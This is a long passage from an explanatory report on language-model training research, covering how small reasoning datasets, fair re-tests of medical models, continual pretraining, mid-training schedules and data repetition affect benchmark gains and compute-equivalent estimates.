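Repeating the test makes the average score more stable. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) found that its model's AIME24 average varied by only about 2 points with eight attempts per problem. But AIME24 has only 30 problems, which are not a representative sample of mathematics however many times the model attempts them. MATH500 has enough problems that chance is very unlikely to explain s1's 8.6-point gain, but it is also the test with the strongest signs of contamination.

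### Newer models and other subjects

In most tests outside mathematics, the first few hundred examples produced smaller gains. *π²* (2026) trained a model to reason over long documents. Training on 100 of its best examples raised the average score by 1.3 points when the model reasoned briefly and by 2.9 when it reasoned for longer. The full set of 922 gave larger gains.

In software work, more data continued to help well beyond 1,000 examples. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a newer model, on between 316 and 100,000 records of an AI agent at work. On a version of SWE-bench Verified, the model scored 24.3% with 10,000 examples, 26.3% with 31,600 and 39.7% with 100,000, with no sign of a plateau. An agent has to learn to use particular tools and respond to their output, and general text probably contains fewer examples of this than of worked mathematics.

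Very small models may need a method other than ordinary fine-tuning on reasoning traces. *Ministral 3* (2026) reports that this fine-tuning made a 3-billion-parameter model wordy and repetitive, and that some of its answers never ended. Training the model to match a larger model's probabilities for each next token, which carry more information than the finished text, reduced the problem.

The October 2026 survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* still concludes that fewer than 1,000 examples are often enough and that structure and quality matter more than quantity. It bases the first conclusion on LIMO and s1, so it adds little independent support. How many examples are enough also depends on the goal. A thousand good ones can make a strong model much better at solving competition problems, but the OpenThoughts results give little reason to stop at a thousand if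 the model is small or the task involves software.

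## Re-tests that give the general model the same advantages

A model trained further on medical text can beat its base model for reasons that have little to do with medicine. Its developers may have searched for the prompt that suits it best, or its training data may have included thousands of exam questions. If the base model had no such help, the difference between the two scores mixes medical knowledge with better preparation for the test. A fair re-test gives the general model the same advantages:

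- *Equal prompting:* researchers choose the wording and the worked examples in the prompt separately for each model, with the same effort.
- *Equal practice:* both models train on the same questions of the type that appears in the test.
- *Equal compute:* a copy of the base model trains for just as long on general text, since almost any further training might help. DeepSeek ran a control like this when it replaced code with general text before the mathematical training.

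### How practice with the format inflates a gain

Suppose a general model answers 50% of a set of medical multiple-choice questions correctly, and a copy trained on medical text and practice exams answers 60%. Both models then train briefly on multiple-choice questions about history and law. The general model learns to compare four options and reply with a single letter, and its score rises to 59%. The medical model could already do this, so its score rises only to 61%. The medical model's lead shrinks from 10 points to 2. If ten times more pretraining would add 10 points to the general model's score, the CEG falls from 10 to 10^(2/10), or about 1.6.

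Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, found an effect of this size in real models. Training on the test task means using knowledge of an evaluation's task type in training, without necessarily using its test questions. For example, some developers now mix instructions and answers into pretraining, and others choose pretraining data by how well trial models do on benchmarks. This differs from contamination, and the researchers don't consider it malpractice.

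The researchers tested 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. They divided them at November 2023, because developers' reports began to mention such practices around then, and fitted this equation:

A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N + r

A is accuracy, C is pretraining compute, and r is the score from guessing. The constant c marks the compute at which models start to do better than guessing, and α is the slope above that point. N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so θ is the average lead of the newer models at equal pretraining compute.

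The newer models led the older ones by 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same data, in three passes. They used about 100,000 questions from other benchmarks' training sets (30 million tokens) for multiple choice, and about 600,000 problems (200 million tokens) for mathematics. For a model pretrained on 2 trillion tokens, such as Llama 2, the multiple-choice fine-tuning takes 0.0045% as much compute as pretraining, and the mathematics fine-tuning takes 0.03%. Afterwards, the newer and older models differed by half a point on each test.

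The researchers also tried the fine-tuned models on five harder tests, without adapting the training data to them.

| Test | Lead of newer models before | Difference after equal fine-tuning | Still statistically significant? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU | 7.3 points | 0.5 | no |
| GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 | no |
| MMLU Pro, with ten options per question | 3.6 | 2.4 | yes |
| GPQA | 1.4 | 0.2 | no |
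| MuSR, multi-step reasoning | 1.5 | 0.0 | no |
| BBH, varied reasoning tasks | 2.5 | 1.5 | no |
| MATH, hardest problems | 1.6 | 1.3 | yes |

The practice data matched MMLU Pro and the hardest MATH problems less well because it mostly had four options per question and contained fewer LaTeX formulas. When the researchers cut MMLU Pro to four options, the remaining lead fell to 1.6 points and was no longer significant. The format therefore plausibly explains part of the gap on MMLU Pro, but nobody has shown that it explains the gap on MATH.

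Another experiment separates the effect of question format from that of knowledge. A benchmark can show a model only the question and check which answer gets the highest probability as a continuation, instead of listing the options and asking for a letter. In this form, the newer models' lead on MMLU nearly disappeared. ARC and HellaSwag normally use this form, and on them the newer and older models differed by only 0.1 and 1.2 points, respectively. When the researchers rewrote these tests as multiple choice, the newer models led by 12.0 and 11.4 points. Memorised answers should have helped in both forms, so contamination is unlikely to be the main explanation.

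### What this means for compute-equivalent gains

A CEG based on published scores reflects every difference between the two models, including practice with the test format. In the same experiments, the fitted MMLU curve for the older models rises above the guessing level at about 1.3 × 10²² operations of pretraining. After training on 64,000 practice questions, that point falls to 5.6 × 10²⁰ operations, a 23-fold reduction. Read as a CEG, this would be a very large gain from a tiny dataset, but much of it must come from learning how to answer multiple-choice questions.

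Practice also changes the baseline from which researchers extrapolate. A straight line fitted to the older models' MMLU scores against the logarithm of compute explained 63% of the variation before practice and 95% after the models had practised on 64,000 questions. Before practice, many of the models scored close to the guessing level, where more compute hardly changes the score. Extrapolating from such a flat baseline produces enormous CEGs, as it did for Minerva. Researchers would get a more trustworthy estimate by fine-tuning every model on the same practice data before fitting the line and comparing the specialist with it.

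The gains from practice still have value. The mathematics data consisted of worked problems, and a model that learns from them to solve new ones has become more useful, whatever it knew before. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also provide one of the better-controlled measurements of what a small dataset adds. They fine-tuned the larger of the older models for a single pass and compared their scores before and after. Scores rose by an average of 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K. For a Llama 2 model, this fine-tuning would take 0.0015% of the pretraining compute for MMLU and 0.01% for GSM8K.

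The result also doesn't prove that newer models have no other advantage. In a separate analysis of the same models, the estimated difference on GSM8K after equal fine-tuning was zero, but its standard error was 3.2 points, so newer or older models could still have a real lead of 5 or 6 points. The standard error for MMLU was only 0.9 points. Some newer models are also much smaller than older ones with the same pretraining compute. Llama 3 8B, for example, roughly matches Llama 2 70B and takes far less computation to run.

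### Medical models and better prompts

In 2023 the best results on medical exam questions came from Med-PaLM 2, which Google had made by fine-tuning a general model for medicine. Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, beat it with GPT-4 and no medical training beyond whatever GPT-4 already had. Their method, Medprompt, worked in three steps:

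1. For each test question, a program found similar questions in the benchmark's training set and put them in the prompt.
2. GPT-4 had written a step-by-step explanation for each of these examples, replacing the explanations that doctors wrote for earlier systems.
3. GPT-4 answered the question several times with the options in a different order, and the most common answer counted.

On MedQA, a set of questions modelled on the American medical licensing exam, GPT-4 scored above 90% and made 27% fewer errors than the best specialist system, which implies the specialist scored about 86%. A later paper, *From Medprompt to o1* (2024), reports that each of the three techniques improved results significantly. Nori and colleagues also set aside a fifth of each benchmark until the end, and GPT-4 did slightly better on those questions than on the rest, so they had not simply fitted the prompts to the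 test.

Medprompt showed that a specialist model's lead over a simply prompted general model can be misleading. The comparison can't isolate the effect of medical training, because the two systems started from different base models, and GPT-4 may have been the stronger one.

Jeong, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, compared each medical model with the model its developers started from. They tested seven language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, most of them trained further on articles from PubMed, a database of biomedical research. For each model and test, they tried all 110 combinations of 11 prompt formats and 10 sets of example answers, and kept the one that scored best on separate validation questions. They counted a win or a loss only if the 95% interval for the difference in accuracy excluded zero.

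With three worked examples in the prompt, the medical models won an average of 12.1% of the comparisons, tied 49.8% and lost 38.2%. The totals were 11 wins, 44 ties and 34 losses. The 89 comparisons are not independent, because the tests include two versions of MedQA and nine subjects from MMLU, but the results make a consistent benefit unlikely. BioMistral-7B was the only medical model that won more often than it lost both with and without examples in the prompt, and both it and its base model scored fairly low.

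The choice of prompt could change which model did better. Clinical Camel, a medical version of Llama 2 70B, won none of its 11 comparisons with the base model and lost 4 when each model had its own best prompt. When both models used the prompt chosen for Clinical Camel, it won 6 and lost none. Apart from the choice of examples, the two models' best prompts on one test differed mainly in punctuation, with asterisks around the word "Question" in one and hash signs before it in the other.

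*The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2024), a longer paper by an overlapping team, shows how much such choices can distort the results. Without examples in the prompt, the medical models won 9% of the comparisons on exam questions. When the researchers chose prompts only for the medical models and counted any higher score as a win, the figure rose to 74%. Of the nine papers that introduced the medical models, six compared the new model with its base model, and none tested whether the difference was statistically significant.

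### Medical models after equal fine-tuning

The longer paper adds three more medical models, tests based on real clinical notes, and a comparison in which both models in each pair get the same supervised fine-tuning.

| Test | Preparation | Medical model wins | Tie | Medical model loses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exam questions | Own best prompt, no examples | 9.0% | 56.2% | 34.8% |
| Exam questions | Own best prompt, three examples | 12.4% | 49.4% | 38.2% |
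| Exam questions | Fine-tuning on each test's training set | 53.8% | 46.2% | 0% |
| Clinical notes | Own best prompt, no examples | 28.0% | 36.0% | 36.0% |
| Clinical notes | Own best prompt, three examples | 26.7% | 16.7% | 56.7% |
| Clinical notes | Fine-tuning on each test's training set | 6.7% | 90.7% | 2.7% |

After equal fine-tuning, the medical models did significantly better than their base models on exam questions in 14 of 26 comparisons and never did significantly worse. So the medical text had taught them something the base models lacked, but the benefit was small, averaging 1.6 points. On clinical notes, the medical models did significantly better in 5 of 75 comparisons, only slightly more than the 2 expected by chance.

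The contrast with the earlier results suggests that many of the losses under prompting had little to do with medical knowledge. With three examples in the prompt, BioMedGPT-LM-7B lost 12 of 13 comparisons on exam questions, but after fine-tuning it won 3 of 4. With clinical notes, it often refused to answer or wrote irrelevant text. When Jeong and colleagues forced all the models to choose an answer letter, the share of losses on exam questions fell from 38% to 15%, while the share of wins barely changed. Further training on articles seems to have made some models worse at giving a usable answer, and fine-tuning restored this ability.

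Some apparent gains on clinical notes probably also come from format. With no examples in the prompt, Clinical Camel and another medical model, Med42-v1, were far ahead of Llama 2 70B, by 20 points or more on some tests. Llama 2 70B had no training in following instructions, whereas both medical models had trained on conversations and exam questions. Only three of the eight note tests were short enough to allow examples in the prompt. With three examples, Clinical Camel won none of the clinical-note comparisons, but Med42-v1 still won two of its three, so format can't explain all of the gains.

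Overlap with pretraining is a likely reason for the small benefit. Widely used pretraining collections already contain PubMed articles, so the medical stage may have repeated much of what the base model had read. Barnett's small transfer gap for mathematics papers fits this explanation. The tests cover only questions with a fixed answer, so a medical model could still be better at explaining a treatment or summarising a patient's history.

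### Separate scores for knowledge and open-ended answers

Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, measured both kinds of performance during training. They continued pretraining eight instruction-following Qwen models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, on 9.5 billion tokens of German medical web text. For the Qwen2.5 models, this took about 0.05% as much compute as the original pretraining. They saved 18 versions of each model during training. To preserve the ability to follow instructions, they then merged each version with the original model by setting every parameter somewhere between its old and new values.

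The multiple-choice questions came from German versions of MedQA and the medical parts of MMLU. For open-ended answers, GPT-5-mini compared the adapted model's responses to 216 medical prompts with the original model's. Preference scores reached 90% of their total gain after a median of 1.7 billion tokens, and multiple-choice accuracy did so after 3.5 billion. Preference scores reached that point first in five of the six models where the researchers could estimate both. With so few models, the difference is not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06), and the researchers treat it as a tendency.

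GPT-5-mini also scored separate qualities of the answers. Helpfulness, clarity and engagement stopped improving early, while factual accuracy kept rising to the end of training, especially in the larger Qwen2.5 models. The models' word use, which can be measured without a judge, settled after a median of 1.9 billion tokens. A developer who stopped at 2 billion tokens because the preference scores had levelled off could end up with a model that sounds like a doctor but hasn't yet learned the facts. The imitation models that copied ChatGPT's style had a similar weakness.

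The gains in preference were still large for some models. Medical training raised the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's score against the general 14-billion-parameter version from 0.26 to 0.46, where 0.5 would mean equal quality. However, doctors did not check the answers, and only two of the eight models scored higher after training on a German version of HealthBench, which grades medical conversations against criteria written by physicians.

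The experiment also lacks a control in which the same models are trained for equally long on ordinary German text, so some of the improvement may come from better German rather than more medical knowledge. One sign of this is that several adapted models also got much better at GSM8K in German, which has nothing to do with medicine.

### Losses outside the domain

The GSM8K scores also show what the models forgot. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the German version.

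| Model | Original | After medical pretraining | After merging with the original |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 4.3 | 0.1 | 3.9 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 31.6 | 24.7 | 32.7 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 44.5 | 40.7 | 45.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.0 | 62.8 | 65.7 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 9.4 | 5.1 | 18.2 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 34.7 | 32.3 | 47.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 71.2 | 57.9 | 72.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.8 | 72.0 | 76.2 |

Medical pretraining lowered the GSM8K scores of seven of the eight models, by as much as 13 points. Merging recovered all or most of the loss in every case, and only Qwen3 8B stayed more than half a point below its original score. General knowledge declined much less. Qwen3 4B, which lost the 13 points, gained almost 2 points on German MMLU before merging. Each of the eight merged models averaged at least as high as its original across five general benchmarks.

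The medical results above are for the merged models, so the models recovered without giving up their medical gains. Merging also takes almost no computation. Both make it an attractive remedy, but the evidence comes from related models with at most 8 billion parameters.

The more common remedy is to mix general text into the domain data. Doll and colleagues cite earlier work in which such mixing preserved abilities, but they relied on merging and did not compare the two. Mixing reduces the damage but does not always prevent it. Que and colleagues limited the loss in their chemistry experiment with a small share of general text, but DeepSeekMath ended up weaker at coding than the finished base model even though its mix included code. Mixing seems to best protect the abilities that the added text covers, so a developer has to know in advance which abilities matter. Training on small supervised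 datasets can also cause forgetting, as the fall in Llama 13B's MMLU score showed.

### When the gain survives

Domain training is most likely to keep its advantage in a fair test when it teaches something the base model had little chance to learn. Minerva is a good example because its base model, PaLM, had seen little properly formatted mathematics. Google fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter versions of PaLM and Minerva on the same MATH problems, which gave both models the same practice, and Minerva kept more than half of its lead.

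The medical models offer weak evidence of the same pattern. After equal fine-tuning, those built on Llama 2 won 9 of 14 comparisons on exam questions, and those built on the newer Llama 3 won 3 of 8. Jeong and colleagues note that newer base models tended to benefit less. If this tendency holds, a result from 2023 is a poor guide to how much the same medical text would add to a current model.

Gains from training in a language other than English may also be more likely to remain when the general model gets the same advantages. Doll and colleagues describe experiments in which Malaquias Junior and colleagues continued pretraining Qwen2.5 models on Portuguese texts about law, medicine and accounting. At equal compute, the specialised models beat the general models at every size, and their advantage grew with model size. But the test measured how well the models predicted the answers to multiple-choice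 questions, not how many they got right.

Targeted training should help most clearly with private records and recent events, since a general model can't have read them. Barnett's invented encyclopedia and the recent news taught to Llama 3 through fine-tuning were data of this kind. A company with private documents should still compare the trained model with the same base model given the relevant documents in its prompt. A gain over a model that has never seen the documents shows only that the information was new to that model, which might have done as well if given the right page.

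## Experiments on when to add domain data

Minerva, Code Llama and s1 each started from an already pretrained model. A developer that does its own pretraining can also mix the domain text into the general text from the beginning, or save it for mid-training, a late stage of pretraining in which selected data gets a larger share of the mix. Until 2025, few researchers had tested whether a fixed amount of domain text helps more at one of these points than at another.

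### The 2020 case for a separate stage

Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues (2020), in *Don't Stop Pretraining*, made the classic case for continuing to pretrain a model on domain text. They started with RoBERTa, which had learned to fill in hidden words in 160 GB of English text. They trained a separate copy on one pass through text from each of four domains, then fine-tuned each copy on two classification tasks. The table gives average F1 scores, which penalize both missed cases and false alarms.

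| Domain and tokens | Task | No extra stage | Domain text | Unrelated text | Task's own text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biomedical papers, 7.6 billion | Chemical–protein relations | 81.9 | 84.2 | 79.4 | 82.6 |
| Biomedical papers | Roles of sentences in abstracts | 87.2 | 87.6 | 86.9 | 87.7 |
| Computer science papers, 8.1 billion | Reasons for citations | 63.0 | 75.4 | 66.4 | 67.4 |
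| Computer science papers | Relations between terms | 77.3 | 80.8 | 79.2 | 79.3 |
| News, 6.7 billion | Partisan articles | 86.6 | 88.2 | 76.4 | 90.4 |
| News | Topics | 93.9 | 93.9 | 93.5 | 94.5 |
| Amazon reviews, 2.1 billion | Helpfulness of reviews | 65.1 | 66.5 | 65.1 | 68.5 |
| Amazon reviews | Opinions in film reviews | 95.0 | 95.4 | 94.1 | 95.5 |

Training on domain text raised the average score by 2.8 points. Without the citation task, which has only 139 test examples, the average gain over the other seven tasks is 1.4 points. Training on unrelated text, a control for extra training of any kind, lowered the score on five tasks, so the subject of the text mattered.

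The last column shows the effect of 100 passes through the task's own training examples, without their labels. This training beat training on domain text on five of the eight tasks, and in one comparison it was nearly 60 times faster. But every copy of RoBERTa got its domain text after pretraining, so the experiment doesn't test whether the same text would have helped more earlier.

### Three designs

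A clean test of timing would fix the stock of domain text, the number of passes through it and the total amount of training. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (Kotha and Liang, Stanford, 2026) comes closest. It fixed the stock and the total, and varied where the domain text appeared within the run. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (Baek, Maini and colleagues, 2026), from DatologyAI, a company that prepares training data for others, also fixed the stock, but its early mixing adds passes. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (Liu, Neubig and Xiong, Carnegie Mellon, 2025) fixed only the total, so at a given mix, starting earlier also meant using more domain text.

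| Experiment | Main or largest model | Domain tokens | Passes | Pretraining tokens | Operations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stanford | 150 million parameters | 4 million | tuned for each domain | 4 billion, including the domain stage | 3.6 × 10¹⁸ |
| DatologyAI | 1 billion | 300 million | up to 33, then fine-tuning | 200 billion | 1.2 × 10²¹ |
| Carnegie Mellon, code | 1 billion | about 23 billion | 1 | 128 billion | 7.7 × 10²⁰ |

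### Mixing a small dataset in from the start

Baek's team pretrained one model on general web text alone. For the other models, they took between 0.1% and 5% of the pretraining tokens from a dataset of music notation, mathematical proofs or chemistry. They then fine-tuned all the models on that same dataset until further passes stopped lowering the loss on held-out domain text.

| Domain | Fall in domain loss from early mixing | Tokens needed to match 200 billion of general text | Share of the gap to a 3-billion-parameter model closed |
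| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Music | 2.0% | 114 billion | 81% |
| Proofs | 1.5% | 128 billion | 133% |
| Chemistry | 0.8% | 143 billion | 23% |

Early mixing was therefore equivalent to 1.4 to 1.75 times more pretraining, beyond the gain from fine-tuning on the same data. This is modest compared with the compute-equivalent gains people have claimed for targeted training. Some of the benefit carried over to test questions, raising scores by up to 6 points on a multiple-choice version of MATH and up to 4 on a music theory test. Mixing in up to 5% domain data hardly changed the loss on general text before fine-tuning, and the early-mixed models forgot less general text during fine-tuning.

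The paper advises developers to add domain data as early as possible, but its own results with less data don't support that. With 30 million tokens of music, the best result at 200 billion pretraining tokens came from a model that saw only general text for the first 180 billion and a 1% music mix for the last 20 billion. That makes 200 million music tokens, or about seven passes. A 0.1% mix over the whole run also makes seven passes, and it did worse. This is a rare pair in which the stock, the passes and the total training are all equal, and the later placement won. (With 3 million tokens, the same schedules mean 67 passes, and both overfitted.)

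Baek and colleagues' main finding is that many diluted passes over the domain data during pretraining, followed by fine-tuning, beat fine-tuning alone. This doesn't show that the passes had to start early, because the experiments on the 300-million-token datasets didn't include a run with the same number of passes packed into the end of pretraining.

### Moving 4 million tokens around

Kotha and Liang measure each schedule by how many times more domain data the baseline would need to reach the same loss.

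| Change | Baseline | Code | Mathematics | Instructions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mid-training | Separate fine-tuning | 9.9 | 6.4 | 2.8 |
| General text mixed into the final stage | Plain mid-training | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Best schedule, with the option of using some domain data earlier | Plain mid-training | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.8 |

Both schedules in the first row, which has the largest numbers for code and mathematics, put the domain data last. They differ in the learning rate. In separate fine-tuning, the rate falls throughout pretraining and then restarts for the domain data. In mid-training, it stays high for most of the run and falls once, over the last 10%, while the model trains on the domain data. A developer who only has a finished model can't get this benefit, and Kotha and Liang ask developers to publish the version from just before the rate falls.

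Moving some of the data earlier brought a further gain of a factor of 1.3 for mathematics and 2.3 for instructions, but no further gain for code. Code was also the least familiar of the three domains, because the general text in this experiment excluded it by design. These results cover only loss on the target domain. The models were too small to do better than chance on test questions, and Kotha and Liang did not report the effect on general performance.

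People without access to pretraining can mix general data into fine-tuning. Developers usually do this to prevent forgetting, but here it also improved performance on the target task. On Llama 3.1 8B, it raised web navigation accuracy by up to 4.5%, from a baseline of 32.9%. In fine-tuning on 200 million tokens of Basque, it raised accuracy on Basque questions by up to 2%. Adding general data requires more training steps, twice as many if it makes up half the mix.

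### Late starts and heavy mixes

In the largest model that Liu and colleagues trained, code made up 20% of the mix from 12.6 billion tokens onward. This stage is called mid-training, although it began only a tenth of the way through pretraining. After fine-tuning on Python, the model's loss on Python was 1.89, compared with 2.17 without the code, and its loss on general text was almost the same either way. A mathematics mix lowered the loss on GSM8K from 0.94 to 0.85 and the general loss from 3.13 to 3.02. No mix made much difference to fine-tuning on LIMA's examples.

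In smaller models, they also varied when code was added and its share of the data. The loss got worse as they moved from 10% code starting at 42 billion tokens, to 20% at 63 billion, to 30% at 84 billion. The two later starts used more code, about 13 billion tokens each compared with 8.6 billion, so a shortage of code can't explain the worse loss. Starting at 105 billion tokens, a mix with 80% code did much worse than one with 10%.

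Liu's team suggests that a model has a window in which it can still adapt easily, an idea close to ossification. But the learning rate fell throughout these runs, so code added late was learned with smaller updates. The Stanford results show how much the learning rate can matter, and Liu's experiment can't separate its effect from a loss of adaptability in the model.

Mid-training on a mix of code and general text also beat a complete switch to code at 83 billion tokens. In the 160-million-parameter model, the mix gave a loss of 2.13 on Python and 5.08 on general text, compared with 2.22 and 5.37 for the switch. The mix used about half as much code, but it also started much earlier, so the benefit could come from the timing, the general text or both.

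### How often to repeat the data

Mixing in a small dataset early only works if the model can train on it many times without memorising it. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested one to seven passes over the data in models of several sizes, each trained on a total number of tokens proportional to its size. The best number of passes was five or six for mathematics, four or five for code, and three or four for Wikipedia and medical text. It tended to be higher for domains with a lower loss (correlation −0.94). When the total share of mathematics stayed fixed, replacing new mathematical text with repeats hardly changed the loss on research papers or news.

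New text still worked better than repeated text. Four passes through a quarter of the mathematics text worked almost as well as one pass through all of it, but results with Wikipedia text were clearly worse after more than two passes.

Baek's team found 10 to 50 passes useful, which is hard to reconcile with these numbers. Their datasets were 0.15% as large as the pretraining run, while Li's were 2.5% to 10%, so the difference might arise because Baek's repeated data was spread more thinly through training. Yet within Li's range, dataset size had almost no effect on the best number of passes. Models also overfit after fewer passes when the learning rate declined earlier. A developer would do better to test repetition on a small model than to copy either figure.

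### Which explanations researchers tested

The best-supported explanation is that scarce data causes less overfitting when general text surrounds it. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) expresses the idea as a formula. If a share p of the training mix is general text, the model minimises

L = (1 − p) × domain loss + p × general loss

The second term holds the model back from changes that fit the domain examples but make it worse at everything else. Baek and colleagues measured the effect directly. In fine-tuning on domain data alone, the loss on held-out domain text began to rise after about five passes. When music was 5% of pretraining, the model was still benefiting after 33. They describe the held-out loss after T pretraining tokens as

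L(T) = A × T^(−a) + C + B × T^g

The first two terms give the loss on the training text, which falls towards C. The last term is the gap between the loss on training text and the loss on held-out text, which grows with repetition. All the constants except A depend on the mix. The formula, fitted to mixes of up to 5%, correctly predicted that a 10% mix would start to overfit at around 70 billion tokens, or 23 passes.

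They also tested whether adding general text to fine-tuning could replace early mixing. It helped, but models with early mixing still performed better. However, the fine-tuning mix contained at most 20% general text, compared with 95% or more in pretraining, so it was a weak substitute.

The evidence on forgetting is partly indirect. Both teams measured less forgetting after fine-tuning, which they attribute to the model having less left to learn. Consistent with this explanation, Liu's team found that the last layer of their code models changed less during fine-tuning. But the fine-tuned models ended up similar with or without mid-training.

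A related idea is that domain data in pretraining helps by reducing the difference between the pretraining and fine-tuning data. Baek's team tested this on English-to-Japanese translation, using 160-million-parameter models pretrained on 20 billion tokens. When they cut the Japanese share of the ordinary text from 10% to 0.1%, the benefit of adding translated sentence pairs early rose from about 2% to 5%. In Liu's experiments, the gain grew with how much closer the added data's word frequencies were to the target's, most clearly in the smallest model. The Stanford result for code goes against the idea, and Baek's team got different results from five standard similarity measures when checking which of its three domains was closest to web text. A developer can't yet reliably predict the benefit from the text alone.

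### Domain data before reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning complicates the choice because it uses compute that could go to mid-training. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) generated arithmetic word problems by program, so they knew exactly what data their 100-million-parameter model had been trained on. They pretrained it on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations, then divided a budget of about a billion more tokens between mid-training and reinforcement learning, both on problems with 11 to 14 operations.

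On new problems of that length, using most of the budget for mid-training and a little for reinforcement learning gave the best single-attempt accuracy. On problems with 15 to 20 operations, using most of it for reinforcement learning after some mid-training worked better, and the combination beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8%. The whole experiment took fewer than 10¹⁹ computing operations. It included no general text, so side effects could not be measured.

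In another test, reinforcement learning could extend the model's skill to a new setting, such as a school instead of a zoo, when that setting made up 1% of the pretraining data, even if the data included only the simplest problems. It could not when the setting made up 0.1% or less. This supports including a little data from every important domain in pretraining, although the researchers did not test whether adding that data during mid-training would also work.

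### What early mixing costs

Mixing in domain data early takes no extra compute for a developer who already plans to pretrain, because domain tokens replace general ones. Other developers can instead download an existing model and fine-tune it. For example, a company with 300 million tokens of proofs could either pretrain a 1-billion-parameter model with the proofs mixed in or fine-tune an existing 3-billion-parameter model.

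- Pretraining on 200 billion tokens takes 6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹¹ = 1.2 × 10²¹ operations.
- Fine-tuning the larger model for five passes takes 6 × 3 × 10⁹ × 1.5 × 10⁹ = 2.7 × 10¹⁹, about 44 times less.
- In use, a model performs about 2 operations per parameter for each token, so the smaller one saves 4 × 10⁹ operations per token.

The smaller model breaks even after about 300 billion tokens of use, which takes eight years at 1,000 tokens per answer and 100,000 answers a day. Baek and colleagues put the break-even point at around 1 trillion tokens, which would take 27 years at the same rate.

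Even this comparison is tilted in favour of early mixing. The small model beat the large one only on proofs, and the large one was pretrained on just 200 billion tokens, far fewer than the models a company can download. Pretraining the small model on 18 trillion tokens, as Qwen2.5 was, would move the break-even point to about 27 trillion tokens of use. Early mixing may get more out of scarce data, but the company has to be able to pretrain a model and must have the data before it starts. For most organisations, fine-tuning with some general text mixed in is the realistic option.

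### How mid-training blurs the compute share

The compute share assumes a clear line between pretraining and what follows. Mid-training removes it, because the developer counts the domain stage as part of the base model. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) documents a recipe for two models, the larger with 20 billion parameters. The first stage makes four passes through 570 billion tokens of high-quality web text, or 2.28 trillion tokens. The second uses a pool of about 1.26 trillion:

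| Second-stage data | Tokens |
| --- | --- |
| Examples in the style of supervised fine-tuning | 351 billion |
| Specialised data | 277 billion |
| Code | 262 billion |
| Synthetic web text | 197 billion |
| Mathematics | 126 billion |
| Other high-quality web text, half of it synthetic | 50 billion |

If the model goes through this pool once, the second stage takes 55% as much compute as the first, and the code and mathematics alone take 17%. The developer's accounts would show no targeted training, since all of it is pretraining. If another company had downloaded the model after the first stage and run the second, that stage would have exceeded the EU's one-third threshold.

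The 351 billion tokens of fine-tuning-style examples would also make any later fine-tuning look more effective for the compute it uses, much as the mathematics in Qwen2.5's pretraining did for s1 and LIMO.
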